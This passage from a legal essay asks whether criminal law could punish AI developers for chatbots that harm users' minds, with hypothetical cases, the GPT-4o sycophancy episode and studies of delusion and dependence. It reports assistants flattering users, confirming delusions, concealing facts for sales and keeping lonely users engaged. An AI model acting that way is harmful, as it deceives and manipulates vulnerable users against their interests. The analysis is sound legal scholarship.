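- medical records, private messages and the testimony of people who knew the user before and during the period, as in You's case;
- signs that the user got worse with heavier use and better during breaks.

Investigators would have to secure the old model early, because the replays are impossible without it. They should also replay ordinary exchanges as well as the worst ones, because picking only a few alarming replies from ten weeks of conversation would exaggerate the difference between the versions.

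In Joan's case such evidence would probably prove causation. The premium aid's share of sales rose from 20% to 34% after the assistant launched. Even if nothing else had changed in the shop, this suggests that only about 41% of the aid's buyers would otherwise have chosen something else. The evidence about Joan herself is much stronger, because the log shows what she wanted and what the assistant left out, and the fitting guide shows that the missing fact would have given her every reason to buy the cheaper aid.

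The prosecutor could probably prove that the farewell replies kept Ines online for longer. Proving that they caused her low mood and the loss of her friends would be harder, because loneliness, a new city and one friend's departure could explain both. If the company had kept a random group of users on the plain good night and asked both groups about their lives six months later, the court would have some evidence of the replies' effects, but only on average.

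In Karl's case, much would depend on the two occasions when he doubted himself. A court might be sure that the update made the difference if the old version, replayed from those points, nearly always questioned the delusion and urged him to get help, and if psychiatrists could explain from his records why he would probably have listened. If the old version agreed with him almost as often as the new one, the court would have to acquit. On the current evidence, there is a reasonable doubt. A legislature that found this unacceptable could punish the dangerous conduct without requiring proof of its result.

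## Finding a person or company with the required intent

Even if the prosecutor proves causation, the developer of Karl's assistant might still deserve an acquittal. The prosecutor must also find someone with the mental element that the offence requires. Engineers, testers, support staff and managers each had a part in what happened, but nobody at the company wanted Karl to fear his neighbour.

### Four levels of fault

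*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) explains that criminal law treats intentional harm as the worst, followed by harm done knowingly, recklessly and negligently. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) retells Jeremy Bentham's example of a hunter who shoots at a deer, knowing that he is likely to hit King William II. With small changes, the example illustrates all four levels. The hunter acts intentionally if he wants the king dead. He acts knowingly if he wants only the deer but is practically certain that the arrow will hit the king too. He acts recklessly if he sees the king riding close by and shoots anyway, and negligently if he never checks who is in the wood.

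Lawyers often count this kind of knowledge as indirect or oblique intent. Bentham's hunter knows only that he is *likely* to hit the king, and countries differ on whether that is enough for intent. English juries may find indirect intent only if the result was virtually certain and the accused realised it. In Germany, accepting a possible result can be enough.

A product with a huge number of users complicates this. In spring 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. A harm affecting one in a million of them would affect 500 people, so the company could be virtually certain that some user would come to harm. But a carmaker is just as certain that people will die in its cars, and people don't think it intends to kill them. Courts handle such risks better with the test for recklessness, which is whether the people in charge knew how large the risk was and had a good enough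 reason to take it.

### Why the model cannot be the defendant

No court can convict a language model under present law. Criminal law applies to human beings and to organisations the law treats as persons, such as companies. A model is neither, and it has no money to pay a fine. Krook adds that an AI system would generally fail the test for the mental element because it has no guilty mind. He expects courts to be cautious about changing this, because patent offices and judges in Europe and the United States have refused to recognise an AI as an inventor. In the British case, the judges discussed the system as a "highly sophisticated tool".

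Krook discusses a proposal from Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch to extend a limited set of strict liability offences, which require no fault, to AI systems. This would avoid the need to find intent. The usual objection to such offences, that they brand blameless people as wrongdoers, does not apply to software, which has no reputation to lose. Krook worries that the proposal would dilute the purpose of criminal law. It would also achieve little in Karl's case, because if a court ordered the developer to delete the model, the developer would bear the loss. A fine on the developer would have the same effect without treating the software as an offender.

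Other scholars have tried to define intent so that it could apply to software. Ashton and Franklin start from the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, under which a person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Because this definition doesn't require planning, they argue that even "model-free" reinforcement learning agents can have intent. These programs learn by trial and error, without building a model of the world to plan with, and once trained they look up what to do in each situation. People also do many things both habitually and intentionally, such as changing gear while driving.

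Ashton and Franklin want such a definition because some wrongs, including deception, depend on intent. A law against these wrongs cannot be enforced against an automated system if nobody can say what the system intended. They also report that ordinary people attribute intent to algorithms almost as readily as to humans.

Even if a court accepted all this, it wouldn't help the prosecutor in Karl's case. The training of Karl's assistant rewarded answers that users liked, not the delusion itself, so Duff's definition could support at most an intention to please him. In the other two cases, people at the companies chose the aims. A definition of algorithmic intent might help to establish what a system was built to do, but the court would still need to know what its builders were thinking.

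### Engineers, testers and managers

Someone who sets up an assistant to convince a colleague that she is losing her mind is using the model as a tool, and has the same intent as someone who sends her anonymous letters for the same purpose. Prosecutors would have little difficulty with this kind of case, but it is probably rare.

Engineers who train a model on ratings usually want it to give better answers. Krook discusses Hal Ashton's proposal to look at developers' indirect intent, which would make them responsible for likely consequences that they knew and understood at the time. Krook applies this to the companion app Replika. Its description promises users "an actual emotional connection", so its designers directly intend friendship, and they may indirectly intend users to spend long periods on the app.

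This approach works for consequences that help the product succeed, but less well for a user's breakdown. In 2023 a Belgian man killed himself after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, which reinforced his despair about the climate. Krook points out that the company's direct aim was an engaging and friendly product, and that the man's death did not serve its interest in keeping his attention. Karl's developer likewise gained nothing from his three weeks in hospital.

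Training can therefore produce manipulation that nobody chose. Engineers select a training signal for one reason, but the model can learn something else from it, and at first nobody knows what it has learned. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to single out gullible users without being instructed to. If nobody foresaw the result, nobody had indirect intent, however harmful the model's behaviour was.

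Once employees start to notice a danger, knowledge of it is often spread among people with different powers. A tester may recognise the danger but have no say in the launch, while the manager who approves the launch may see only a summary showing that users prefer the new version. Recklessness also depends on which risk each of them recognised. A person can know that a model agrees too readily, for example because it praises bad poetry, without imagining that it might help drive someone into psychosis.

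### What OpenAI knew about the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's account of its withdrawn GPT-4o update is unusually detailed about who noticed what before a release. The company ran automated tests of each update's ability and behaviour, had experienced staff chat with the model, checked it for safety, and gave it to a small number of users. The safety checks that could stop a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

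OpenAI launched the April 2025 update to GPT-4o because a trial with users had gone well, and its automated tests had also generally looked good. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but the company had not explicitly included it in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but this work had not yet become part of its release process.

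Once the company had decided to launch, events moved quickly:

- On Thursday 24 April the company began the release, and it finished the next day.
- Over the weekend staff monitored early use and feedback. By Sunday it was clear to them that the model was not behaving as expected, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the problem.
- On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.
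- On Friday 2 May the company published its detailed explanation and called the launch "the wrong call".

If the proposed offence had existed and the update had caused someone a severe mental injury, this account would not show that the company acted with purpose or knowledge. It would be easier to argue that the company was reckless when it released the update. A prosecutor would stress that the company already knew about sycophancy and launched despite its testers' doubts. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's own behaviour rules had "an entire section on how the model shouldn't be sycophantic". But a company can know that a model may flatter users without being aware that an update might severely damage a user's mind. The company also judged that each change had looked beneficial by itself and that the combination may have caused the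 problem.

Negligence is the better description. The company had a rule against a behaviour, knew the behaviour was a risk, and had no test for it before release. Its later admission of a mistake doesn't prove that anyone foresaw the harm, because people judge their decisions differently once they know the outcome. This evidence also comes from accounts the company wrote for the public, so a prosecutor would want the testers' original notes and the messages between the people who approved the launch.

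The staff's speed over the weekend helps the defence, because people who act this fast are hard to portray as indifferent to the risk. They made a partial fix about two days after completing the release, and most of the delay after that came from restoring the old version safely.

OpenAI would be in a much weaker position if the same thing happened again. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials went well. It also wrote that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Its managers could no longer claim to be unaware of the danger. OpenAI's published account also makes the danger foreseeable for other developers, which is enough for negligence. To prove that their managers were reckless, a prosecutor would have to show that they actually knew about the risk.

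### Published rules and internal tests

OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In it, OpenAI promised not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. The company would have trouble dismissing the document as marketing, because OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the company's "formal framework for model behavior".

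OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, among them minimising harm and supporting people's ability to choose for themselves. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the "foreseeable consequences" of a model's actions. Under the Spec, a model should also not slant an answer merely because it thinks the user wants it slanted that way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in substance to the old and quotes a passage criticising a model that "optimizes for immediate approval".

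If Karl's developer had published the same rules, they would show that the company understood the general danger of training a model to please. The company would also struggle to argue that its staff could not have been expected to consider foreseeable consequences, since it expects its model to consider them. But the rules would not prove that any manager knew the March update violated them.

OpenAI has acknowledged in both versions that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. The defence could use this to show that the company never promised perfection, and the prosecution could use it to show that the company knew its models might misbehave. Both arguments are weak, because a general warning is little evidence about one particular update.

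If the company's internal tests had scored each version for sycophancy, and the managers released the March update after seeing its score get much worse, a prosecutor could come close to proving that they knew the update agreed with users too much. To prove recklessness, the prosecutor would still need evidence that they recognised the danger to vulnerable users. Good results on a serious test would help the defence, even if the test later turned out to have missed something.

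If a company never tests its assistant for manipulation, nobody there will have seen a bad test result. That ignorance weakens a charge of recklessness, though it supports one of negligence. Courts should also be careful about treating a developer's published rules for its assistant as admissions of guilt, because developers would then be safest publishing nothing.

### When a manager's crime becomes the company's

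A company has no mind, so the law attributes to it the state of mind of someone who works there. Under US federal law, a company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Germany doesn't convict companies of crimes, although it can fine them when their managers commit offences. Bublitz and Merkel work in Germany, so their offence would apply only to individuals there.

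English law traditionally required the guilty person to be the company's "directing mind and will", usually a director or someone to whom the board had delegated its powers. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a shop had advertised washing powder at a reduced price and then charged a customer the full price. The House of Lords held that the shop's manager was not the company for this purpose, so Tesco escaped conviction. The rule made large companies harder to convict than small ones, whose directors often make such decisions themselves.

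Parliament relaxed the rule for certain economic crimes in 2023 by making companies liable for offences by their senior managers. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* explains that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends this to all crimes, if the manager acts within the "actual or apparent" scope of their authority. Apparent authority is what outsiders would reasonably think the manager has. The 2023 law defined senior managers as people with a significant role in running the whole organisation or a substantial part of it. A head of product at an AI company might well qualify, but a tester would not.

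If Parliament created an offence against mental integrity, the new rule would automatically apply to it. The rule would make it easier to convict the company, but only if one senior manager had committed the offence, including its mental element. Suppose a tester knows that an update feeds suspicions, the head of support knows that complaints are rising, and the head of product knows only that users like the update. The company is not guilty because none of them is.

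American courts have sometimes been more willing to combine what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash payments, after the trial judge had told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge. This approach makes more sense for a reporting duty than for recklessness, because a company can have every relevant fact in its files without anyone having weighed the danger and decided to accept it.

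The British extension may also be hard to use against foreign developers. Wiggin describes it as covering crimes that senior managers commit within the UK, but many of the people who approve a model's release work in California.

### Whether carelessness should be enough

If manipulation were itself a kind of carelessness, it might be unnecessary to find someone who knew about the harm. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* defines it as negligent influence. On his account, a persuader chooses a method because it helps the other person see the reasons for doing something, while a manipulator chooses whatever works without caring whether it reveals those reasons. People who sulk or use charm to get their way can therefore manipulate others without planning to or even realising it.

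Klenk suggests that this makes manipulation easier to prove. An investigator can ask whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons, instead of looking for a hidden aim. The companion company chose its farewell purely by how many users kept talking, so it would have made the same choice whether or not the reply helped them to decide sensibly. A record of that test is close to documentary evidence of what Klenk means by negligence.

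Training on ratings is a less clear case. OpenAI says it also considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, so it cares about more than whether users like them. A developer that trained only on users' approval would fit Klenk's account much better.

But Klenk uses "negligence" in a technical sense, whereas lawyers use it to mean carelessness about a risk of harm. A company that chose a farewell purely because it kept users talking would be manipulating them on Klenk's definition, but it would not be negligent in law if it then studied those users carefully to make sure that none of them suffered. A developer who built an honest tutor but forgot to test it on distressed pupils might be negligent in law without manipulating anyone.

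Klenk's definition is also far too wide for a crime. It covers a politician who gives good arguments for protecting the environment only because they win votes, and parents who get a small child into a coat by whatever means work. Klenk accepts that manipulation is often harmless and that its wrongness depends on the context. He convincingly describes how companies can manipulate without malice, but he doesn't show that they deserve punishment for it.

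There is a stronger case for ordinary legal negligence, since some serious crimes rest on it. English law punishes gross negligence that causes death as manslaughter, and German law punishes people who negligently injure someone's body. Punishing negligence would also remove the advantage a company gets from never testing its models. Another attraction, which Ashton and Franklin mention, is that a court can compare the conduct with that of a reasonable person without having to establish anyone's state of mind.

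These arguments are stronger for surgeons and drivers than for conversation. The offence would apply to everyone, so a negligence version could make Karl's brother a criminal if he had carelessly agreed with Karl about the colleagues in February. People ought to be more careful with someone in Karl's state, but they should hardly go to prison for carelessness. It is also hard to say what a reasonable developer would do, since one of the leading companies had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025. The standard for developers is becoming clearer, and regulators and civil courts can enforce it without waiting for a criminal offence.

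The offence should therefore require at least recklessness. This need not let companies escape liability by avoiding evidence, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance much like knowledge. In the United States, the accused must have believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A company that cancelled a test because it feared the result could meet that standard, but one that never thought of running the test would not.

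### The three cases before and after the companies knew

In Joan's case, the retailer's managers wanted the assistant to steer customers towards the premium aid and keep quiet about the basic one, so the influence was purposeful from the first day. They also had the fitting guide, although the prosecutor would have to show that the people who wrote the instructions had read it. But the managers could want a profitable sale without wanting, or even foreseeing, severe interference with a customer's mind. A complaint from Joan would prove that they knew what the instructions did to customers with mild hearing loss, and continuing after that would look dishonest. Even a dishonest motive would not make them guilty, because the offence requires undermining a person's mental control and the assistant never undermined Joan's.

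The developer of the retailer's assistant has an even stronger defence. It let operators write their own instructions. OpenAI's 2025 Spec also gives operators, which it calls developers, "broad latitude" on the theory that those who restrict their users too much will lose business. The developer in Joan's case had banned deceptive uses and had never seen the retailer's prompt. If customers had sent it the prompt with their complaints and it had kept supplying the model, a court could ask whether it was knowingly helping the retailer.

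In Karl's case, the managers' level of fault changes in the fourth week. Before then, their only warning was the two testers' remarks, and they were probably negligent. They were reckless only if someone in charge had realised what such agreement could do to a person like Karl.

After the fourth week, the managers had 40 complaints about this problem and took it seriously enough to open a review, but they left the update running for another five weeks. English law has a close parallel in *R v Miller* (1983). A squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room without doing anything about the fire. He had started it by accident, but the House of Lords upheld his arson conviction because he failed to act once he knew of the danger he had created.

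The managers will answer that the 40 complaints may have come from a tiny share of users, and that they needed time to find out whether the update caused the problem. A week or two of investigation might have been reasonable. But OpenAI's staff changed their system prompt within about two days of completing the release, so Karl's managers would have to explain why they did not at least try a similar stopgap. Without a good explanation, a court could find them reckless.

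A German court might reach a different result on the same facts. German law has no separate category of recklessness, so it divides people who see a risk into those who accept the result and those who seriously trust that it will not happen. Managers who thought "if a few users break down, so be it" would have acted with intent. Managers who sincerely believed that the review would finish before anyone came to harm would only have been negligent, and Bublitz and Merkel's offence would not cover them unless the legislature extended it to negligence.

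Timing causes a further problem for the prosecutor in any country. She can best prove fault for the weeks after the complaints, but causation is harder to prove for that period. For the release itself, causation is somewhat easier to argue, but the evidence of fault is much weaker. She can't combine the harm from the first weeks with the knowledge from the later ones, which is one reason a legislature might prefer a separate offence of continuing after notice.

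Ines's case offers the best evidence of fault. The company aimed from the start to keep people talking when they wanted to leave. At first its managers may have thought the winning reply was a harmless hook, like the last line of a chapter. That became harder to believe after the analysts reported on lonely users and the product manager asked for a study of them.

The product manager recognised the risk but could not order the study, and she probably isn't senior enough to make the company liable. Her superiors could order it but postponed it twice. If they did so because other projects were more urgent, they were careless. If their messages show that they expected bad news and preferred not to have it in writing, a court could find that they knew enough to be reckless. It could then convict them and, under the British rule, the company too, provided that the harm to Ines was serious enough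 and the other elements were proved.

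## Deciding whether the mental harm is serious enough

Ines sleeps badly, feels low and has lost touch with her friends, but her doctor found no mental disorder. If prosecutors in England or Germany had to prove an injury to her health, they would almost certainly fail, however reckless the company was. Bublitz and Merkel's offence could protect people without a diagnosis if the interference with their minds was severe, though courts would have to work out what "severe" means.

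### Where English courts draw the line

The English rule comes from a 1991 dispute over a missing engagement ring. Mike Chan Fook suspected that Sidney Martins, a French student lodging with Chan Fook's fiancée's family, had stolen it. He questioned Martins aggressively, dragged him upstairs and locked him in his room. Martins tried to escape through the window, fell and broke his wrist. At the trial, the prosecution argued that his terror before the fall was itself "actual bodily harm".

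In *Regina v Mike Chan Fook* (1993), the Court of Appeal quashed Chan Fook's conviction. It accepted that the body includes the brain and nervous system, so a psychiatric injury can be bodily harm. But fear, distress and panic do not count, nor does any other state of mind that is not evidence of an identifiable clinical condition. Unless the defence admits the injury, the prosecution must call an expert to prove it.

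The House of Lords confirmed the rule in *Regina v. Burstow; Regina v. Ireland* (1997), two cases without physical violence. Ireland had made silent phone calls to three women, mostly at night, and Burstow had stalked a woman until she developed severe depression. Lord Steyn distinguished such illnesses from simple fear and from "problems in coping with every day life", and left psychiatrists to decide exactly where to draw the line. An assistant's words could therefore cause this kind of injury if they made a user ill.

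Whether a case goes ahead can depend on the diagnosis. In the Court of Appeal's *R v D* (2006), a woman had killed herself after what appeared to be years of abuse by her husband. One expert thought the evidence supported a diagnosis of depressive disorder, but two others found psychological damage and no recognised illness. The prosecution argued that psychological damage, which it defined as an impairment of mental functioning, should be enough. The judges rejected this argument, partly because of precedent and partly because the change would have made the law too uncertain. They added that the case could have gone ahead if the prosecution had relied on the first expert alone.

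A diagnosis is less certain than this suggests. Orr, a legal scholar, points out that psychiatrists' manuals exist to guide treatment and describe mental conditions as matters of degree, whereas a court needs a yes or no answer. In *R v D*, the judges quoted a medical expert who had told the Law Commission, the official law reform body, that the grey area between mental health and illness was too large for this legal purpose.

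### What German courts require

German courts look for a physical effect as well as a mental one. According to the Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 1995), threats, insults or shocking news injure a person's health only if they put the body, in the widest sense, into a pathological state that doctors can verify physically.

The BGH (2013) applied this test to the case of a woman whom a holiday acquaintance had pursued online and by letter. She had crying fits, migraines and trouble sleeping, and missed 30 days of work, mostly for psychological reasons. She later changed jobs and moved to another city. The trial judges had found a short reactive depression, and she had been diagnosed with an adjustment disorder. The BGH held that none of these findings established a bodily injury and ordered a new trial. It said that crying and a racing heart could be normal reactions to threats, though a "massive"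 depression might be enough together with other circumstances.

Eleven years later, the BGH (2024) upheld a conviction in which the victim, a school pupil, had trouble sleeping and concentrating and was anxious about loud noises and leaving the house. The judges held that these symptoms together met the test. In another decision, published by the online law journal HRRS, the judges were not satisfied that a witness's flashbacks met the test. The requirement of a bodily effect has not made outcomes easy to predict.

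### Why Bublitz and Merkel look beyond brains and diagnoses

Both countries protect the mind by treating it as part of the body. Bublitz and Merkel accept that mental states may depend entirely on the brain, but they object that nobody can yet describe mental disorders in physical terms well enough for the law to use those descriptions in place of mental ones. Psychiatrists still identify many disorders by their symptoms, so calling these disorders brain injuries adds little evidence and takes sides in an unresolved philosophical dispute.

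To tell harm from harmless change, a court has to consider what happened to the person's thoughts, feelings and abilities, because an effect on the brain is not enough to show harm. Lord Steyn supported treating anxiety disorders as bodily harm by observing that fear and anxiety are functions of the brain, but so is the ordinary fear he excluded. Learning a language also changes the brain without injuring the person.

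Clinicians do consider these things when they make a diagnosis, but diagnoses leave gaps. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), an article on chatbots and mental health, describes users who report "spiritual awakening" experiences that are not recognised as mental illness but can be profound and destabilising. Diagnoses also don't cover a healthy person whose decisions someone else has secretly steered.

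Their threshold would instead depend on the interference itself. A court could ask how much the person's mind changed, for how long, how important the affected beliefs or abilities were, and whether the person could still work, sleep and make decisions. This would protect someone like the wife in *R v D*. But the judges in her case rejected a similar test as too uncertain, and a legislature that adopted this one would have to answer their objection by listing such factors in the statute.

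### Which harms would count

The table ranks the main harms that people attribute to assistants by how badly each harm usually damages a person's ability to think and cope. The ranking covers only seriousness, on the assumption that the prosecutor can prove everything else.

| Harm | English psychiatric injury | German bodily injury | Bublitz and Merkel's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | Yes | Very probably | Yes |
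| Suicidal crisis | Only with a recognised illness | Only with a verifiable bodily effect | Usually |
| Dependence on the assistant | Not by itself | Not by itself | If the user can no longer control it |
| Withdrawal from other people | No | No | Only if extensive and lasting |
| Changed beliefs | Only if part of an illness | Only if part of an illness with bodily effects | Only if profound and important to the person |
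| Lost time | No | No | No |

A suicidal crisis can be more dangerous than a psychosis, but suicidal thoughts are not an illness in themselves, and in *R v D* even a suicide did not prove one. Dependence is difficult because the World Health Organization recognises a gaming disorder but no equivalent for chatbots. The changes of opinion in the persuasion experiments fall far below all three thresholds.

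### How common the gravest harms are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that, in a given week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The three groups overlap. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* calculated that 0.07% of the 800 million weekly users at the time was about 560,000 people. On the same basis, 0.15% would be 1.2 million.

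These people were not necessarily ill, and ChatGPT had not necessarily harmed them. Among 800 million people, hundreds of thousands would be psychotic or manic in any week even if chatbots did not exist. OpenAI also warns that a system for detecting something rare produces false alarms. Suppose that 30 in every 100,000 users really are psychotic or manic, and that the system flags 25 of them along with 45 healthy users. It would wrongly flag fewer than one in 2,000 healthy users, yet it would report a rate of 0.07%, and most of the people it flagged would be well.

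Patients in psychiatric records were certainly ill. *Aarhus University's New research* reports that a search of records in central Denmark found 38 patients whose illness seemed to have got worse through chatbot use. The most common problems were delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. According to Futurism, the records covered about 54,000 patients and contained 181 mentions of chatbots. The 38 cases cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm, because doctors may never have asked most patients about chatbots.

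*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) collects 35 reported cases in which psychotic symptoms began or worsened around the time of AI use. Individual reports show that such symptoms can have other causes. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), drugs set off the patient's mania, and the chatbot then appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who began spending most evenings with a chatbot after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and started treatment.

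*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' chatbot use, says that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that existing evidence cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The lack of a special diagnosis would not prevent a court from finding the harm serious, since mania and delusional disorder are recognised illnesses whatever their cause, but whether a chatbot caused the harm would remain in doubt.

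### Distorted beliefs in ordinary conversations

Most distorted beliefs never lead to admission to a psychiatric ward. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such beliefs in everyday use in *Who's in Charge?*, where they had language models classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and elsewhere, were studying "disempowerment", which they define as a person's beliefs becoming inaccurate, or their judgements or actions no longer reflecting their own values.

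About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In 0.048%, or roughly 720 conversations, there were signs that this had happened, such as the user acting on a false belief. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways that did not reflect their values, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it.

One group of conversations closely resembles Karl's. Users asked whether they were crazy, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of surveillance and seldom suggested professional help. Some users who adopted such beliefs ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most still expressed the beliefs rather than regret, so a legal system that relied on victims' complaints would miss many of them. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate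 or severe potential for disempowerment.

The study does not show how many people suffered a serious injury. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation and could not tell what the user had believed before it. The consequences they counted ranged from cancelled subscriptions to legal trouble and damaged health. The classifier's severity ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, so it could still confuse "moderate" with "severe". But the researchers think their figures are probably too low, because people who act on a false belief often don't come back to report it.

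### Dependence, loneliness and benefits

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from MIT and OpenAI, reports a randomised experiment on dependence and loneliness. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

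The differences between these groups were tiny. People who discussed personal topics ended up about 0.03 points lonelier on a four-point scale than people who chose their own topics, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. The engaging voice left people about 0.11 points less dependent on a five-point scale than text did. However, people spent longer with the engaging voice, and the comparison held time spent constant, so it would partly hide any harm the voice did by keeping them talking. The advantages of the voice versions also faded with heavier use.

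Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent at the end, and socialised less with other people. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so people who were already struggling may have talked to the chatbot more. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. The experiment had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the experiment is weak evidence about someone like Ines, who spends more than three hours.

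Some chatbots help people. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), a psychiatric editorial that is otherwise highly critical, describes a randomised trial in which Therabot, an AI therapist built by researchers at Dartmouth, reduced symptoms of depression more than a waiting list did. Participants felt a bond with it similar to the one people form with a human therapist. The result shows that conversation with a machine can relieve an illness, but not that a general-purpose assistant or a companion app does so.

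Benefits to other users would not excuse a severe injury to Karl, but they would matter in deciding whether the company was reckless, because a risk is easier to justify if the product also relieves a great deal of suffering. If the product both helps and harms the same person, as it does Ines, the court has to consider both effects before deciding how badly the company interfered with her mind.

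### Small effects on millions of people

An effect too small to matter to any one person can still matter to a country. Suppose a product change makes 10 million users 0.03 points lonelier, the difference Fang and colleagues found for personal topics. If users' scores initially form a bell curve with the same average (2.22) and standard deviation (0.77) as the participants' scores at the start of that study, the share scoring above 3.5 rises from about 4.8% to 5.2%, which adds about 40,000 very lonely people.

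Yet if everyone moved by the same amount, none of the 40,000 suffered a severe interference. A typical person among them went from 3.49 to 3.52. A prosecutor could search all their chat records and not find a victim of the proposed crime. The same average could also arise if one user in 50 became 1.5 points lonelier and nobody else changed. Then there might be 200,000 people with a serious complaint, but the prosecutor would have to find them and prove each case separately.

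Regulators can act without an individual victim. They can make a company measure such effects, change a default setting or pay a fine based on the total harm, and they can relax their rules if better studies find no effect. OpenAI's own figures suggest that this kind of pressure could improve models' replies. The company estimated that one model update cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. A regulator could ask every large developer for a comparable improvement and check the results.

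A company that makes millions of people slightly worse off may do more total harm than one that puts a single user in hospital, and its fine should reflect that. But a conviction for severely interfering with someone's mind should require that at least one person suffered interference that severe.

### Joan, Karl and Ines

Joan's anger, shame and few weeks of bad sleep would not meet any of the three thresholds. The conversation itself changed only her choice between two hearing aids. She lost money and some confidence, but her case is closer to ordinary regret than to severe interference with her mind.

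Karl's delusional disorder and three weeks in hospital would easily qualify in England and under the proposal. They would very probably qualify in Germany too, although the prosecutor would have to present evidence of his physical condition. She should also expect to be asked whether his deterioration was an injury in its own right, because he already had symptoms. In 2013 the BGH wanted the trial court to address that question about the stalked woman's mother, who was already receiving psychiatric treatment when the harassment made her worse. Karl went from telling his brother that colleagues were talking about him to barricading himself in his flat. If the prosecutor could prove that the assistant caused that deterioration, nobody could reasonably call it minor.

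Ines's case is the only one of the three that the choice of threshold could decide. She has no disorder, so she has no psychiatric injury in English law, and the woman in the German case had more symptoms than she does. Under Bublitz and Merkel's threshold, the prosecutor could point to eight months of growing use, lost sleep and abandoned friendships. The defence could reply that one of the friends moved away, that Ines values the companion, and that nobody has shown she is unable to stop. On this evidence the court should acquit the company that makes her companion. If she had repeatedly deleted the app, reinstalled it each night and begun missing work because she could not stop using it, the interference would be severe even if no doctor could diagnose a disorder.

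## Checking which existing laws already apply

On the evidence so far, a court should acquit in all three test cases. Joan kept control of her mind, nobody can be sure that the update made Karl ill, and Ines's harm is not severe enough. A new crime is justified only where existing law leaves a gap, so these acquittals might be a reason to widen the proposed offence if no other law applied. But several existing laws require less proof than the proposal does.

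### France's offence of psychological subjection

The enacted law closest to Bublitz and Merkel's proposal comes from France's campaign against cults. French law already punished people for abusing a weakness caused by age, illness, disability or pregnancy, and prosecutors could charge a cult leader with embezzlement or rape. But UNADFI, a French association for victims of cults, explains in its survey *Panorama des décisions rendues en matière d'abus de faiblesse* (2015) that no offence took account of the psychological hold itself. In 2001 Parliament therefore extended the offence of abuse of weakness to victims in a state of "psychological or physical subjection".

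The 2001 law still required the accused to use that state to lead the victim into something seriously harmful. In 2024 Parliament gave subjection an offence of its own. The government's explanation, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à renforcer la lutte contre les dérives sectaires*, was that cult abuse had changed and the law had to adapt. Under the final text, in the Journal officiel's *Loi no 2024-420 du 10 mai 2024* (2024), the prosecutor must prove that:

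- the accused placed or kept a person in psychological or physical subjection;
- the subjection resulted from serious or repeated pressure, or from techniques capable of altering the person's judgement;
- it seriously damaged the person's physical or mental health, or led them to do or not do something, to their serious detriment.

The maximum sentence is three years in prison and a fine of €375,000. It rises to five years and €750,000 if the victim is a minor, if the victim has a particular vulnerability that is obvious or known to the accused, or if the accused used an online service or digital medium. Any two of these circumstances raise it to seven years and €1 million. An AI assistant is always a digital medium, so the maximum would be at least five years. French courts can also convict companies and fine them up to five times as much as a person.

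The French offence requires no lie, threat or diagnosis, which is what Bublitz and Merkel want. But "subjection" suggests lasting domination, so a restaurant that spiked a customer's drink once would probably not be guilty. The word is also vague, and Italy's Constitutional Court annulled a comparable offence of mental subjugation in 1981 partly because it was vague. The French text reduces this vagueness by specifying the means and requiring serious harm. It also lets courts ask specialised government services for written advice, although those services may not assess the accusations themselves.

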